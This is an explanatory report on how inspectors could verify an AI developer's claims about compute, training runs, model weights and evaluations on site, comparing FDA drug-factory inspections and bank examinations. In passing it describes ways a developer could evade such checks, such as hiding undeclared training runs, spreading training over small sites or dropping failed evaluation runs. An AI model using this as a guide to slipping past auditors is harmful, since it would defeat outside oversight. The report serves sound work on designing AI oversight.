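# What inspectors could verify in person during a site visit to an AI developer

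## What a site visit is and what an AI developer has on site

In a site visit, or on-site inspection, outsiders go to a firm's premises and look at its systems, records and staff to test what the firm has said. Governments have long used such visits to oversee drug factories, banks, slaughterhouses and nuclear plants. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) began to admit outside assessors on comparable terms only in 2026. The visitors test claims, meaning specific statements by the developer that evidence could support or contradict. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" to mean confirming whether such a claim is true, and gives the example of a figure for the computing power used to train a model.

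Developers already publish a good deal about their models, usually in a document that accompanies each release. This document is a summary written by the developer's own staff, who choose what to leave out. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test, and rarely lets anyone judge whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Outsiders know least about models that companies use internally and never release, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Testing a model over the internet fills some of these gaps, but only for the version that the developer makes available. A visitor to the site can ask for the material behind the summary, choose which part of it to examine, and question the person who produced it when something does not fit. How much the visitor can verify depends on the claim and on what evidence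 remains from making the model.

### How a model is made and where it leaves traces

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large collection of numbers called weights or parameters that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A training program sets the weights by starting from more or less random values and repeatedly adjusting them so that the model's output comes closer to the examples it has to imitate. Anyone who copies the finished weights has the model.

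Staff start by collecting text, images and computer code. They remove duplicates and unwanted material, then split the rest into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This stage leaves files from before and after the filtering, the filter code, logs of what the filters removed, and contracts with data suppliers.

The main training run, known as pre-training, comes next. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators (chips built for AI training calculations), according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Engineers measure a run's compute, the amount of calculation it uses, in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A run of this size leaves entries in the software that assigns jobs to chips, a log of the model's error rate over time, a long period of heavy electricity use and, if the chips belong to someone else,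 a bill. The training program also saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals, and these record how the weights changed during the run.

Developers then refine the model on smaller sets of examples and graded tasks, alternating this with testing until they are satisfied with the results. The tests, or evaluations, measure what the model can do and whether it refuses the requests it should. Each evaluation run can leave a record of its settings and score, and a transcript of everything the model wrote and did. When a model is released, the developer also has minutes from whoever approved the release, and more copies of the weights on the machines that answer customers. By then the developer usually has several versions of the model. Brundage and colleagues list checkpoints, internal research versions, previews for partners and customer variants, all kept side by side. A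 visitor therefore first has to establish which version a claim is about.

Most of these traces are files, which a visitor can inspect from the developer's offices. The chips are usually in data centres elsewhere, and often another company owns the building and everything in it. According to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, cloud companies own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, while Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory use capacity from their parent companies. Epoch AI's list of large data centres shows Amazon as the owner of a site at New Carlisle that Anthropic uses, and Oracle as the owner of one at Abilene that OpenAI uses. The owner may even be a competitor. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Anthropic agreed to take the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre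 with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, from SpaceX, which owns the rival laboratory xAI.

When a developer rents its data centre from another company, inspectors who visit only the developer's offices will see no chips, and those who visit only the data centre will meet staff who know the power supply and the servers but may not know what the developer was training. Visiting the data centre also requires the owner's permission as well as the developer's. However, the owner keeps its own records of what it supplied, which inspectors can check against the developer's.

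An inspector walking through a data centre can see that the hardware exists and roughly how much of it there is, but not what it is being used for. Axios' *What it's like inside the data centers powering the AI boom* describes a test hall with closet-sized racks, roaring cooling fans and pipes under a glass floor, and a nearby campus where one building has almost 40 backup generators. Some companies had refused to give the reporter a tour, and server halls are typically off-limits even to people who get onto the campus. The racks look and sound much the same whether the chips are training a declared model, training an undeclared one or answering customers, so inspectors would need instruments, software or records to learn how the hardware is used.

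### Forms of visit

Visits differ in how much warning the developer gets and how long the visitors stay. So far, visits to AI companies have depended largely on the company's agreement.

A scheduled visit is the easiest to arrange. The developer prepares rooms, laptops and system accounts, and the visitors know whom they will meet. But as Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a predictable date also gives the company time to curate documents and influence how staff behave. A fixed end date can also cut off an inquiry just when something unexpected has turned up. The visitors can instead stay until they have completed an agreed list of tests, but then neither side knows in advance what the visit will cost.

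Short-notice and unannounced visits, which nuclear inspectors and food and drug regulators both use, take away most of the time to prepare. They are awkward at an AI developer because visitors need vetting, accounts and supervision before they can see much, and engineers might have to pause or change a large training run to accommodate them. Surprise is more useful for checking procedures and what engineers say than for checking hardware, because a developer with a week's warning could easily rewrite a procedure or coach an engineer but would struggle to install or remove a hall full of accelerators.

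After an incident, visitors have a fair idea which logs to ask for because they are investigating a known event. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, made such a visit to OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Visits after an incident may come too late to prevent harm, and outsiders often depend on the company to tell them that an incident occurred.

The remaining form is a continuous presence, in which embedded assessors work at the company for an extended period. These are outside evaluators with access close to an employee's, though people also use the term for evaluators who come for only a few weeks. In the United States, regulators keep at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and nobody may slaughter animals for human food without a federal inspector present. Charnock and colleagues favour this model for AI because developers change their internal systems so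 often that a finding may be out of date within weeks. However, it ties up scarce experts, and assessors who share an office with the people they assess may come to adopt their views. One remedy is for colleagues who never work on site to review the findings.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as feasible today, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. That seems right for inspectors who walk through the halls. An assessor with a standing account on the developer's systems comes closer to continuous monitoring, but sees only the activity those systems record.

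### Systems, staff and documents

Whatever the form of the visit, the evidence comes through three channels. Charnock and colleagues call them infrastructure, personnel and documentation.

Access to systems means that the visitor works with the live software, including permission settings, storage, monitoring tools and the models themselves. The main advantage is that the visitor can run tests, which may expose faults that no document or staff member could reveal because nobody at the company has noticed them. However, unfamiliar systems take time to learn, live tests can disrupt real work, and this kind of access exposes the most valuable secrets.

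Staff know how people actually do the work, including shortcuts that are not in the manual. A visitor can ask two engineers the same question separately and compare their answers. But staff may be less candid in front of outsiders, or move sensitive discussions to a channel that the visitors cannot read.

Documents, including logs, cover events before the visit, which the other channels mostly don't. Live systems show the present, and staff members' memory of last year's training run is a poor substitute for its log. But the developer produced the documents and, unless the visitors can search for themselves, also chose which ones to show.

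Each channel makes up for weaknesses in the others. Suppose a policy document names 40 people who can open the weights, but the permission system lists 43 accounts. An engineer explains that the extra three belong to automated backup programs, which a dozen people outside the 40 can control. Inspectors who read only the document would have got the wrong answer, and if they had checked only the permission system, they would not have known what the extra accounts were for. The engineer would probably never have mentioned the programs without being asked.

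Charnock and colleagues accept that much of this could in principle happen remotely, through shared files and video calls, but they expect physical presence to help in two ways. A developer can use a company laptop in a locked room to show material it would hesitate to send over the internet, and a visitor already in the building can follow up an odd answer more quickly.

### Four kinds of claim

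For a visitor, the kind of evidence that could settle a claim about AI development matters more than the claim's subject. It helps to distinguish four kinds of evidence.

Claims about the present physical state concern things that exist during the visit, such as chips in a hall or a file on a disk. The visitor can inspect them directly and recount them if the first count seems wrong. Computing hardware is well suited to such checks. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief for policymakers, describes compute as detectable and quantifiable, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. Even for hardware, the finding holds only for the day of the visit and the places the visitor entered.

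A visitor cannot observe a process that has already ended, and examining the chips today does not show what they computed last spring. To check a claim about a past process, the visitor has to rely on records, and also has to find out whether somebody made them at the time, whether anyone has altered them since, and whether they describe the same run as the claim.

A claim that a safeguard works is even harder to verify, because it concerns what would happen in circumstances that may never have arisen. If nobody has ever tried to steal a model's weights, the logs will show no break-ins whether the access controls are strong or weak. Even complete and honest records therefore can't show that the safeguard works, and somebody has to test it by attacking it. A successful attack proves the claim false, but a failed one shows only that the safeguard withstood that attack, by that team, in the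 time they had.

Absence claims state that something does not exist or did not happen, such as that there was no undeclared training run or that there is no further copy of the weights. No object or record can show this directly, so a visitor has to account for every place the thing could be and find it in none of them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which concerns devices that would attest to what chips compute, says that if verifiable records cover all or nearly all the significant work in a data centre, one can conclude that no significant forbidden work took place there, though this conclusion applies only to that data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests inspecting data centres during construction to prevent anyone from building in a hidden room for undeclared chips. It also concedes that developers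 are getting better at spreading training over many small sites, which makes inspections for hidden clusters less effective.

Brundage and colleagues also suggest that it is hard to verify the absence of hidden training runs. They describe four levels of audit. At the first, which they guess would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and the second, at $1 million or more, auditors can catch carelessness but would miss an undisclosed training run. The third level, with years of access and a full account of compute use, could reveal a major undisclosed run. Only the fourth, which includes short-notice inspections of facilities, is meant to catch relatively small ones. In January 2026, they judged that neither the third nor the fourth level was feasible yet.

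This ordering is rough, but it seems to hold for claims of similar breadth. Testing whether one badge opens one door is easier than reconstructing a three-month training run, even though the ordering ranks safeguards as harder to verify than past processes. It also helps inspectors that a single undeclared checkpoint is enough to refute a claim that none exist, even though no amount of searching could fully confirm that claim.

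### The example developer

An invented company makes it easier to compare methods of checking. The example developer has released one model and declares the following.

| Declared | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| It has 100,000 accelerators, each with a rated speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second | Present physical state |
| The accelerators ran for 90 days to train the model | Past process |
| The model is dense and has 10¹² parameters | Present physical state |
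| Training used 5×10¹³ tokens | Past process |
| Staff filtered hazardous biology out of the training data | Whether a safeguard works; on a strict reading, absence |
| 40 named staff can reach the weights | Whether a safeguard works |
| Staff carried out 1,000 evaluation runs before release | Past process |

The figures are realistic, though no longer remarkable. The rated speed is about half the 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second that Epoch AI gives for Nvidia's H100 chip. According to Epoch AI, the largest site in the world was equivalent to 100,000 H100s in September 2024 and about 760,000 by May 2026. "Dense" means that every parameter is used to process every token, whereas some other designs use only a fraction of them at a time.

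The parameter count is a claim about the present because the weights are in storage during the visit and a simple program can count them. The claim that the 90-day run produced these weights is about the past, and counting them does nothing to establish it.

The statement about biology contains three claims. The first is that staff ran a filter, which is a matter of record. The second is that the filter catches text that would help someone make a biological weapon, which is a claim about a safeguard. The third is that no such text remained, which is an absence claim about 50 trillion tokens. A person reading 300 words a minute without sleep would need more than 200,000 years to read them all.

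The list of 40 staff is a similar case on a smaller scale. A visitor can read the names in a minute, but the claim is mainly that the controls keep everyone else out.

No row of the table purely claims that something doesn't exist or didn't happen. This is typical, because developers tend to leave such claims implicit. Readers of the declaration will assume it is complete, with no second training run, no other copy of the weights, and no evaluation runs left out of the count. A visitor who finds records of all 1,000 evaluation runs has confirmed the declared number, but still does not know whether staff carried out 1,400 and dropped the 400 that went badly.

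## Checking reports against raw records: drug-factory inspections

Drug regulators also have to worry about test results that a company leaves out. To sell a medicine in the United States, a company sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an application with figures from its own laboratories, and the FDA has to decide whether they are true and complete. Until the late 1980s, the FDA largely trusted companies' figures. After a scandal over generic drugs, it began preapproval inspections, in which investigators visit the factory and compare the application with the records it is based on.

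The FDA also conducts surveillance inspections of plants whose drugs are already on sale, and for-cause inspections when a complaint or other report suggests a problem. Preapproval visits most resemble checking an AI developer's claims, because investigators arrive with a document of specific statements to test.

### From arrival to written observations

The FDA doesn't visit every plant named in an application. According to the FDA's *Preapproval Inspections* (2026), the manual in force since August 2026, a team of reviewers first considers the plant's record, the difficulty of making the drug and any doubts about the data. The team may decide that a report from a trusted foreign regulator is enough, or ask the plant to send its records. If the team wants a visit, the investigators read the manufacturing part of the application, review the faults found on earlier visits, and ask the reviewers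 which figures they doubt. When investigators need to watch the plant make a new drug, the FDA aims to give 60 days' notice so the plant can arrange its schedule, but reserves the right to come at any time.

Federal law lets investigators enter a drug factory at reasonable times and inspect it within reasonable limits. According to the FDA's *Analysts on Inspection* (2019), a manual for laboratory scientists who join these visits, the team arrives, shows its credentials and hands a notice of inspection, Form 482, to the most responsible person on the site. Abroad, it shows only its credentials. The lead investigator briefly explains the reason for the visit, but may be vague if a specific suspicion prompted it. Throughout the inspection, the team records which batches it reviewed and the name and title of everyone who provided information. It also copies documents that support its findings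 and numbers them as exhibits.

On every preapproval visit, investigators check that the plant is ready for commercial production, that it makes the drug as the application describes, and that the application's data are sound. To compare the plant with the application, they watch the production line and laboratory at work, then go through the records of the batches that the company used in its studies. Shipping papers, equipment logs and ingredient inventories help them check those records because people made them for other purposes. A batch record can look in order and still be wrong, for example if the plant never received enough of the active ingredient to make the batch.

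Before leaving, the investigators give management a list of the faults they observed, on Form 483. Typical entries would be an unexplained gap in a series of laboratory tests, or quantities of raw material that don't add up. The company can reply with evidence that it has corrected the problem. Meanwhile the investigators write a longer report, and the FDA's inspection staff recommend whether to approve the application. Grounds for withholding approval include misrepresented data, failing results that the company left out without good reason, and a refusal to allow the inspection.

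### Tracing one figure

Suppose an application states that tablets from a certain batch contain 99.1% of the labelled dose. Laboratories often measure this by liquid chromatography, in which an instrument separates a dissolved sample into its ingredients and plots a peak for each. The area under each peak is proportional to the amount of that ingredient. To convert the area into a percentage, the analyst also injects a standard solution of known strength. If the standard gives an area of 2,000,000 units and a sample prepared to the same strength gives 1,982,000, the result is 1,982,000 ÷ 2,000,000, or 99.1%.

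Investigators work through this in reverse. They open the instrument's original file, confirm the two areas and repeat the division. Then they compare the sample and standard weights in the analyst's notebook with the printout from the balance. They also check that the batch number, analyst, instrument and time agree across these records. If everything matches, the figure has what the FDA calls factual integrity, meaning that the original record exists and leads to the number in the application.

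The number could still mislead, so the investigators open the whole series of injections from that day. They might find 14 where the laboratory's summary lists 12, and see that the two missing injections came from the same batch and gave 93%, below a permitted minimum of 95%. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a faulty pump, but the laboratory should have investigated at the time and kept the failed results with its reasons for rejecting them. The FDA uses the term "contextual integrity" for whether the surrounding records support the reported figure or reveal unreported failures. An inspector checking whether an AI developer ran 1,400 evaluations and reported 1,000 would also need to open the full set of records.

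FDA investigators check a sample of the numbers rather than tracing every one. The agency lets them choose the most important data sets or pick figures at random, and suggests checking results on shelf life, impurities, how evenly the dose is spread across tablets and how quickly a tablet dissolves. Random selection keeps the company from preparing only the figures it expects investigators to ask about.

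### What makes a record worth tracing

Tracing a figure to its source achieves little if someone could have invented the source last week. In the FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), where CGMP stands for current good manufacturing practice, the agency sets five tests of a good record, known by the acronym ALCOA:

- **Attributable.** The record identifies the person who did the work. If four analysts share a login, nobody can tell which of them changed a result.
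- **Legible.** Other people can read it, including years later.
- **Contemporaneous.** Staff made the record when they did the work. They may not write on scrap paper and copy the figures into a notebook afterwards, and chromatography software should save after each injection, since an analyst who saves only at the end could drop a bad one.
- **Original, or a true copy.** A printout often isn't enough. It may leave out the part of a plot where a contaminant would appear, and nobody can reprocess it.
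- **Accurate.** The record gives the correct result.

The FDA also expects records to be complete. This matters just as much, because a company can mislead with accurate records by removing the unfavourable ones.

Most of these tests depend on metadata, the information needed to understand a value. The FDA gives the example of the number 23, which is meaningless without a unit such as milligrams. For an investigator, the more useful metadata are the time of the measurement, the identities of the user and instrument, and the audit trail, a time-stamped log of who created, changed or deleted a record. In chromatography, the trail should include the settings that determine where each peak begins and ends. An analyst can shrink an impurity's peak by changing those settings without altering the measurement itself, so the FDA wants laboratories to keep the result of every reprocessing, not just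 the last.

Someone with full rights over a computer might be able to undermine its audit trail by deleting files or altering settings, so the FDA recommends giving those rights to staff who aren't responsible for the data. For paper records, a laboratory can issue numbered blank forms and account for each one afterwards, which makes it harder for an analyst to throw away a form with a bad result and fill in a new one. Comparing the forms issued with the forms returned is a simple example of reconciliation, which means comparing two separately kept records of the same activity.

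### What companies have tried to hide

The simplest fraud is to leave out failing results. A company might drop certain batches from its shelf-life study, or repeat a test until a sample passes and report only the pass. The FDA calls the latter "testing into compliance" and has found laboratories disguising it. Before measuring a product, a laboratory normally runs a standard solution to check that the instrument works. Some laboratories injected the product during these trial runs to find out whether it would pass before starting the official test. The trial runs leave files on the instrument's computer, but an investigator who opens only the folder of official results would miss them.

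Backdating is common enough that the FDA lists it among the warning signs of unreliable data, along with results for tests nobody ran and results copied from an earlier batch. The time on the instrument file may contradict the date on the report, or there may be no instrument file. Staff may also write a missing record after an investigator asks for it. A computer file's creation time can expose this, but it is harder to detect on paper, which is one reason for using bound notebooks with numbered pages.

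Other companies destroy records they can't explain. In late 2022 FDA investigators at an Intas Pharmaceuticals factory in India found plastic bags full of torn and shredded quality-control documents, and reported that an employee had poured acid over printouts from a laboratory balance. The investigators discovered the problem only because they looked at the rubbish as well as the files staff brought to the meeting room.

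The FDA warns its investigators that a "shadow factory", a subcontractor that the application doesn't mention, may be making the drug instead of the plant they are inspecting. Investigators are supposed to consider whether the work seems beyond the plant's abilities, then use production records to establish whether it made the batches. A tour isn't enough to establish this, because a plant kept for show may contain all the right machines.

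### Ranbaxy

A deception can last a long time even when a regulator inspects, as it did at Ranbaxy, then India's largest drug maker. In 2004 the company asked one of its executives, Dinesh Thakur, to check the data it had sent to regulators around the world. His team compared the submissions with the company's own records and found that Ranbaxy had invented data for many products. Senior management learned of the findings, but the practices continued. Thakur resigned in 2005 and wrote to the FDA that August.

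In early 2006 the FDA inspected two of Ranbaxy's Indian factories, at Paonta Sahib and Dewas, and found incomplete test records and an inadequate programme for testing shelf life. To test shelf life, a company stores samples at a set temperature and humidity and tests them every few months to see how the drug ages. Ranbaxy had done some of these tests on the same day, or within a few days of each other, but reported dates months apart. It had also refrigerated samples for unknown periods before testing them, which could make a drug appear to last longer than it would on a pharmacy shelf.

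Ranbaxy continued to deceive the FDA after investigators visited the plants, giving false test dates in annual reports it filed in 2006 and 2007. Federal agents searched its New Jersey offices in February 2007, and in September 2008 the FDA stopped imports of more than 30 drugs from the two factories. In May 2013, more than eight years after Thakur's review, Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, and the company agreed to pay $500 million.

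An insider exposed the fraud, and inspectors then confirmed parts of it. Thakur could compare the company's submissions with its records across many products and countries, and he knew which records to distrust. An investigator with a week at one plant can check only a sample of them. Inspections still had value, because Thakur's word would have been much weaker without the test records from the factories. The case suggests that a company can pass some visits while misreporting a good deal, and that inspectors need to give staff a private way to contact them.

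### How often inspections find serious faults

After each visit the FDA decides whether the faults it found justify regulatory action, which is its most serious classification. *Drug Safety* (2024), a report by the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 13% of drug inspections received this classification in the 2019 fiscal year. The share rose to 30% in 2021, mainly because the FDA visited a different mix of plants. It made only 365 inspections that year, during the pandemic, compared with 1,671 in 2019, and a larger share of them followed a specific suspicion. The number of serious cases didn't rise, and by 2023 the percentage was close to its earlier level.

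More recently, The Medicine Maker's *Tightened Surveillance* reported that 93% of sites worldwide had favourable inspection results in an FDA review covering the 2024 fiscal year. That implies serious trouble at about 7% of them, but the figure isn't directly comparable with the GAO's because it counts sites rather than visits.

These percentages cover all kinds of serious manufacturing faults, from contamination to false data, but only those that investigators noticed. Nobody knows how many frauds the investigators missed, so a low rate could mean that most factories are honest or that dishonest ones hide their fraud well.

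Inspections are also infrequent, mostly because the FDA has too few investigators. It made 1,065 inspections in the 2023 fiscal year, and 4,743 establishments were subject to inspection in January 2024, so it reached fewer than one in four even if it visited none twice. Between late 2021 and June 2024, the FDA hired 105 people into its main pool of about 230 drug investigators and lost 105, which left it with many inexperienced investigators. By March 2026, it had 200 inspectors for human and animal drugs and planned to hire 45 more, according to *FDA official* (Eglovitch, 2026).

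There is some evidence that stopping inspections does harm. *FDA's lack of onsite inspections may have compromised drug quality, study says* (Eglovitch, 2023) describes research in *Health Affairs*, led by the economist Emily Cuddy, on inspections from 2012 to 2022. The research concluded that the pause in inspections during the pandemic may have harmed drug quality. This is uncertain because the pandemic also disrupted factories and supply chains.

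### Announced and unannounced visits

The FDA has long inspected American factories mostly without warning, while giving foreign ones up to 12 weeks' notice. CIDRAP's *New report highlights weak FDA oversight* quotes the GAO's concern that the notice gave foreign plants a chance to fix problems before investigators came. Sweeney (2025) explained in *The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates* that the FDA gives notice to make sure the right records and staff are available, and because foreign trips require visas and travel arrangements.

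In March 2022, the FDA began a trial in India and China to find out what difference advance notice makes. One group of plants gets at least eight weeks' notice of an inspection. The other group's inspections are called unannounced, though plants may get up to 72 hours' notice, sometimes under an hour. The FDA planned about 250 inspections of each kind. The GAO reports that by May 2024 the FDA had started 110 unannounced and 32 announced inspections, and expected to need several more years before the final evaluation.

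The first phase in India did show that unannounced inspections cause fewer practical problems than one might expect. Investigators arrived at one plant that had gone out of business and another whose staff said it wasn't ready, and both times they moved to a different plant the next day. Twice they found another country's regulator already there, which caused no difficulty. The main added burden was staffing, since the FDA sent two investigators on each unannounced visit for safety, where one had usually been enough.

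In May 2025 the FDA announced that it would expand unannounced inspections abroad. Figures from the FDA (2026) cover the inspections by its offices in India and China up to early August 2026:

| Office | Fiscal year | Inspections | Share unannounced | Unannounced, approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 2025 | 139 | 47% | 65 |
| India | 2026, to date | 76 | 87% | 66 |
| China | 2025 | 192 | 19% | 36 |
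| China | 2026, to date | 114 | 61% | 70 |

The number of surprise visits, calculated in the last column from the other two, nearly doubled in China. It hardly changed in India, where the share of surprise visits rose because the office made far fewer announced ones.

None of this shows whether surprise visits find more problems. *More Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Food and Medical Facilities*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, reports that the FDA, in announcing the expansion, said it had found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home despite the advance notice. But DCAT Value Chain Insights' *Evaluating FDA's Foreign Mfg Inspections* reports that the GAO found similar levels of deficiency at foreign and domestic drug plants between 2018 and 2020. The FDA's statement covers food as well as drugs, which may explain part of the difference. Both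 findings compare countries, which differ in much besides the amount of warning. Surprise probably helps against torn records and last-minute forgeries, but the size of the benefit is unknown.

### Which of these conditions AI developers meet

FDA investigators can trace a figure to its source because the law requires drug companies to keep the underlying records. Companies must document work as they do it, keep complete data from all tests, and let the FDA inspect and copy the required records, including an email that authorises the release of a batch. AI developers keep logs, checkpoints and transcripts mainly because their engineers find them useful, and the developers largely decide what to keep and for how long. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation on training and testing, but that documentation is more like a drug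 application than the notebooks and instrument files behind it. An AI developer that deleted a failed evaluation run would probably not break any rule as specific as those for drug laboratories.

The records that do exist could be quite good by the FDA's standards. Software writes a training log during the run, usually with the time and the machine, so the log is contemporaneous and legible. Attribution is weaker if engineers start jobs through shared accounts. An inspector would also have to find out who can edit or delete the logs, because AI developers have no general duty to deny that access to the team whose work is logged.

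A drug company validates its manufacturing method by showing that full-scale batches give consistent results, and then repeats that method, so an odd batch stands out. AI developers have no equivalent for training, because they carry out each large run once, often with methods that differ from the previous run's, and engineers may change settings along the way. An odd log entry could therefore be a sign of concealment or just ordinary research. Evaluations are easier to standardise. A developer could fix the procedure in advance and try it on a model whose score it already knows, much as a laboratory tests a standard solution before the product.

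Retesting is the condition AI developers could meet most easily. FDA laboratories can test samples to check a company's method or to establish that the drug in a study was the one in the application. Investigators on preapproval visits normally collect samples only if reviewers ask for them or something looks suspicious. Unlike tablets, which age and are used up by testing, a model's weights don't age, and an inspector can test an exact copy as often as necessary if the developer has kept the right version and the original test settings, and allows access. Scores may differ slightly between runs because models can answer the same question differently. The inspector would still need records made at the time of the original testing, because a retest would not reveal whether the developer had tested five earlier versions and discarded the results.

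## Testing controls from inside: bank examinations

A bank can report every figure correctly and still get into trouble because nobody stops its staff from taking too much risk. Bank supervisors therefore examine how a bank makes decisions as well as whether its numbers are right. Drug investigators look at a factory's procedures too, but mainly to decide whether they can trust its products and data. Bank supervisors also judge whether managers know what risks the bank is running and act on warnings. Some of the example developer's claims need the same kind of judgement. Its list of 40 people who can reach the weights means little unless someone keeps it up to date and responds when a 41st account appears.

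In the euro area, the European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks with help from national authorities. In the United States, several agencies share the work, including the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The ECB calls its visits inspections and the US agencies call theirs examinations, but the methods are similar.

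### Setting up on the premises

The ECB's *Guide to on-site inspections and internal model investigations* (2018) describes the procedure in detail. The ECB appoints a head of mission to lead the team and usually gives the bank a few weeks' notice, with a minimum of five working days. The team can also arrive without notice, typically after an incident.

Before the first meeting, the head of mission sends the bank a request for information. The request generally covers the organisation chart, written procedures for the area under inspection, and data files such as a list of every loan in a portfolio. The inspectors can then choose what to examine before anyone at the bank suggests where to look.

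The bank also has to provide a lockable room near the staff whose work the team is inspecting. Inspectors get read-only access to the relevant computer systems and must refuse any offer of permission to change data. This protects the bank as well as the inspectors, who can't later be blamed for an altered record. The bank may appoint a senior contact person to arrange meetings, but inspectors can approach any other employee directly and meet them without the contact person present.

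American examiners have similar rights. The FDIC's *Basic Examination Concepts and Guidelines* (2025) states that they must have access to all of a bank's records and employees, and tells them to report serious obstruction to their regional office. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) estimates that an examination takes a team of up to a dozen people six to twelve weeks.

### Following one loan

Inspectors check whether staff follow the written procedures by doing a walk-through, in which they trace one transaction from start to finish. Suppose a bank's policy requires two officers to approve any business loan above €1 million. The inspectors pick a €3 million loan and examine the customer's application, the valuation of the property securing the loan, the credit rating, both approvals, the contract and the payment record. If the second approval is time-stamped two days after the money left the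 bank, the control failed, even though the file contains every required document.

They then ask the staff what happened. ECB inspectors compare the documented process with what employees say they do, and at least two inspectors attend any significant interview. The second officer might explain that she was on holiday and that colleagues always make the payment before getting the second signature when a customer is in a hurry. Her answer would point to a regular practice at the bank, which is a more serious finding than one late signature.

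Computer settings can also contradict a policy. The FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* warns that in some examinations, the written policies were satisfactory but system settings allowed staff to break them. In the example, the inspectors would check whether the payment system blocks a loan with only one approval or merely displays a reminder.

One loan may be an exception, so inspectors also examine a sample of files. American examiners measure their coverage of commercial and agricultural loans with the loan penetration ratio, which FDIC OIG (2022), a memorandum from the FDIC's inspector general, defines as:

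loan penetration ratio = value of the loans reviewed ÷ total value of such loans

If a bank has 800 loans worth $2 billion, and examiners read the files of the 40 largest, worth $900 million, they have covered 45% of the money but only 5% of the files. Choosing the largest loans makes sense when the worry is that large losses could cause the bank to fail. It works less well against fraud, because a dishonest manager who knows the method can keep the false loans small.

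Random selection helps with that. The FDIC's *Compliance Manual* (2006), in its instructions on community lending, recommends random selection over judgement because it removes bias from the choice, and discourages examiners from letting the bank's managers pick the files. Random selection also makes the chance of finding a fault easy to calculate. If a share *p* of a large number of files has a certain fault, the chance that a random sample of *n* files includes at least one with the fault is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a sample of 60 and a fault in 5% of files, the chance is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%, but it falls to about 6% if only one file in a thousand has the fault. Random samples therefore suit claims about how staff usually behave, but would be unlikely to find one undeclared training run in a log of thousands of jobs.

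Examiners also save time by relying on the bank's own auditors. The FDIC tells examiners to test the auditors' work rather than repeat it, and to base more of their conclusions on internal reports once the tests show that the bank's risk management is sound. This is sensible when examiners have a few weeks to review thousands of files, but they may miss problems that the bank's auditors missed or agreed to overlook.

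### Findings and repairs

ECB inspectors grade each finding from F1 (low impact) to F4 (very high impact). Other ECB staff check the draft report for consistency before the head of mission sends it to the bank and presents it at an exit meeting. The bank has two weeks to comment in a table with columns for the disputed passage, the bank's comment and the head of mission's answer. The table becomes an annex to the final report, so readers can see what the bank disputed and whether the inspectors accepted its comments.

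Most of these inspections lead to recommendations, though the ECB can also issue a binding decision. If it does, the bank must submit an action plan, and the ECB monitors the repairs until it is satisfied. The OCC's *Bank Supervision Process* (2018) expects such a plan to address the cause of a fault, set deadlines and name the people responsible. Examiners then check the bank's documents to confirm that it did what it promised, and afterwards check separately that the repair works and is likely to last. A bank that bought new loan-approval software as promised would pass the first check, but it would fail the second if its staff still paid out loans before they were approved.

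American supervisors also rate each bank from 1 (the best) to 5 on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity (its ability to pay what it owes on time) and sensitivity to markets. They then give the bank an overall rating on the same scale, with special consideration for management. The FDIC says good management is often the most important element in a bank's success. The bank's board sees the ratings, but the public generally does not.

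### Inspection teams and resident teams

The FDIC examines most of its banks at a point in time, sending a team that works through its programme, reports and leaves. It examines larger, more complex or riskier banks throughout the year, with targeted on-site reviews, constant monitoring and frequent meetings with management.

Some agencies go further and keep examiners at the bank. According to *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay proposing similar arrangements for AI, the OCC tends to station staff permanently in large banks' offices, while British regulators tend not to. In 2014, the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people working exclusively on each of the eight most important American banking groups. A team like this learns whom to ask and what is normal for the bank, and can watch a problem develop between formal examinations.

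The ECB combines the two approaches. A standing team monitors each large bank all year, mostly from outside, and separate inspection teams visit for specific investigations. Members of the standing team can join an inspection but may not lead it, so someone less attached to earlier judgements signs the report.

Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026), a set of slides from a research conference, reports that examiners add information that public data lack, and that on-site examinations and proximity make that information more valuable. It also reports that supervisors typically identify troubled banks before they fail. The outcome then depends on whether anyone makes the bank change.

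### Silicon Valley Bank: known faults, no repair

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups and their investors, grew from $71 billion of assets in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023, depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (Tarullo, 2026) ranks it as the third-largest bank failure in American history.

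That April, the Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision. Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, led the review. Examiners had found weaknesses in the bank's planning for a run on deposits in late 2021. In May 2022 they criticised its board, risk management and internal audit, and in August they lowered its management rating. They began drafting a memorandum that would commit the bank to fixing the problems, but had not delivered it when the bank failed seven months later. By then the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks.

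When the bank's model showed that rising interest rates would hurt its income, the managers changed the model's assumptions, which made the risk look smaller. The Federal Reserve's review also faulted the supervisors for not understanding how vulnerable the bank was and for moving too slowly on the problems they did identify.

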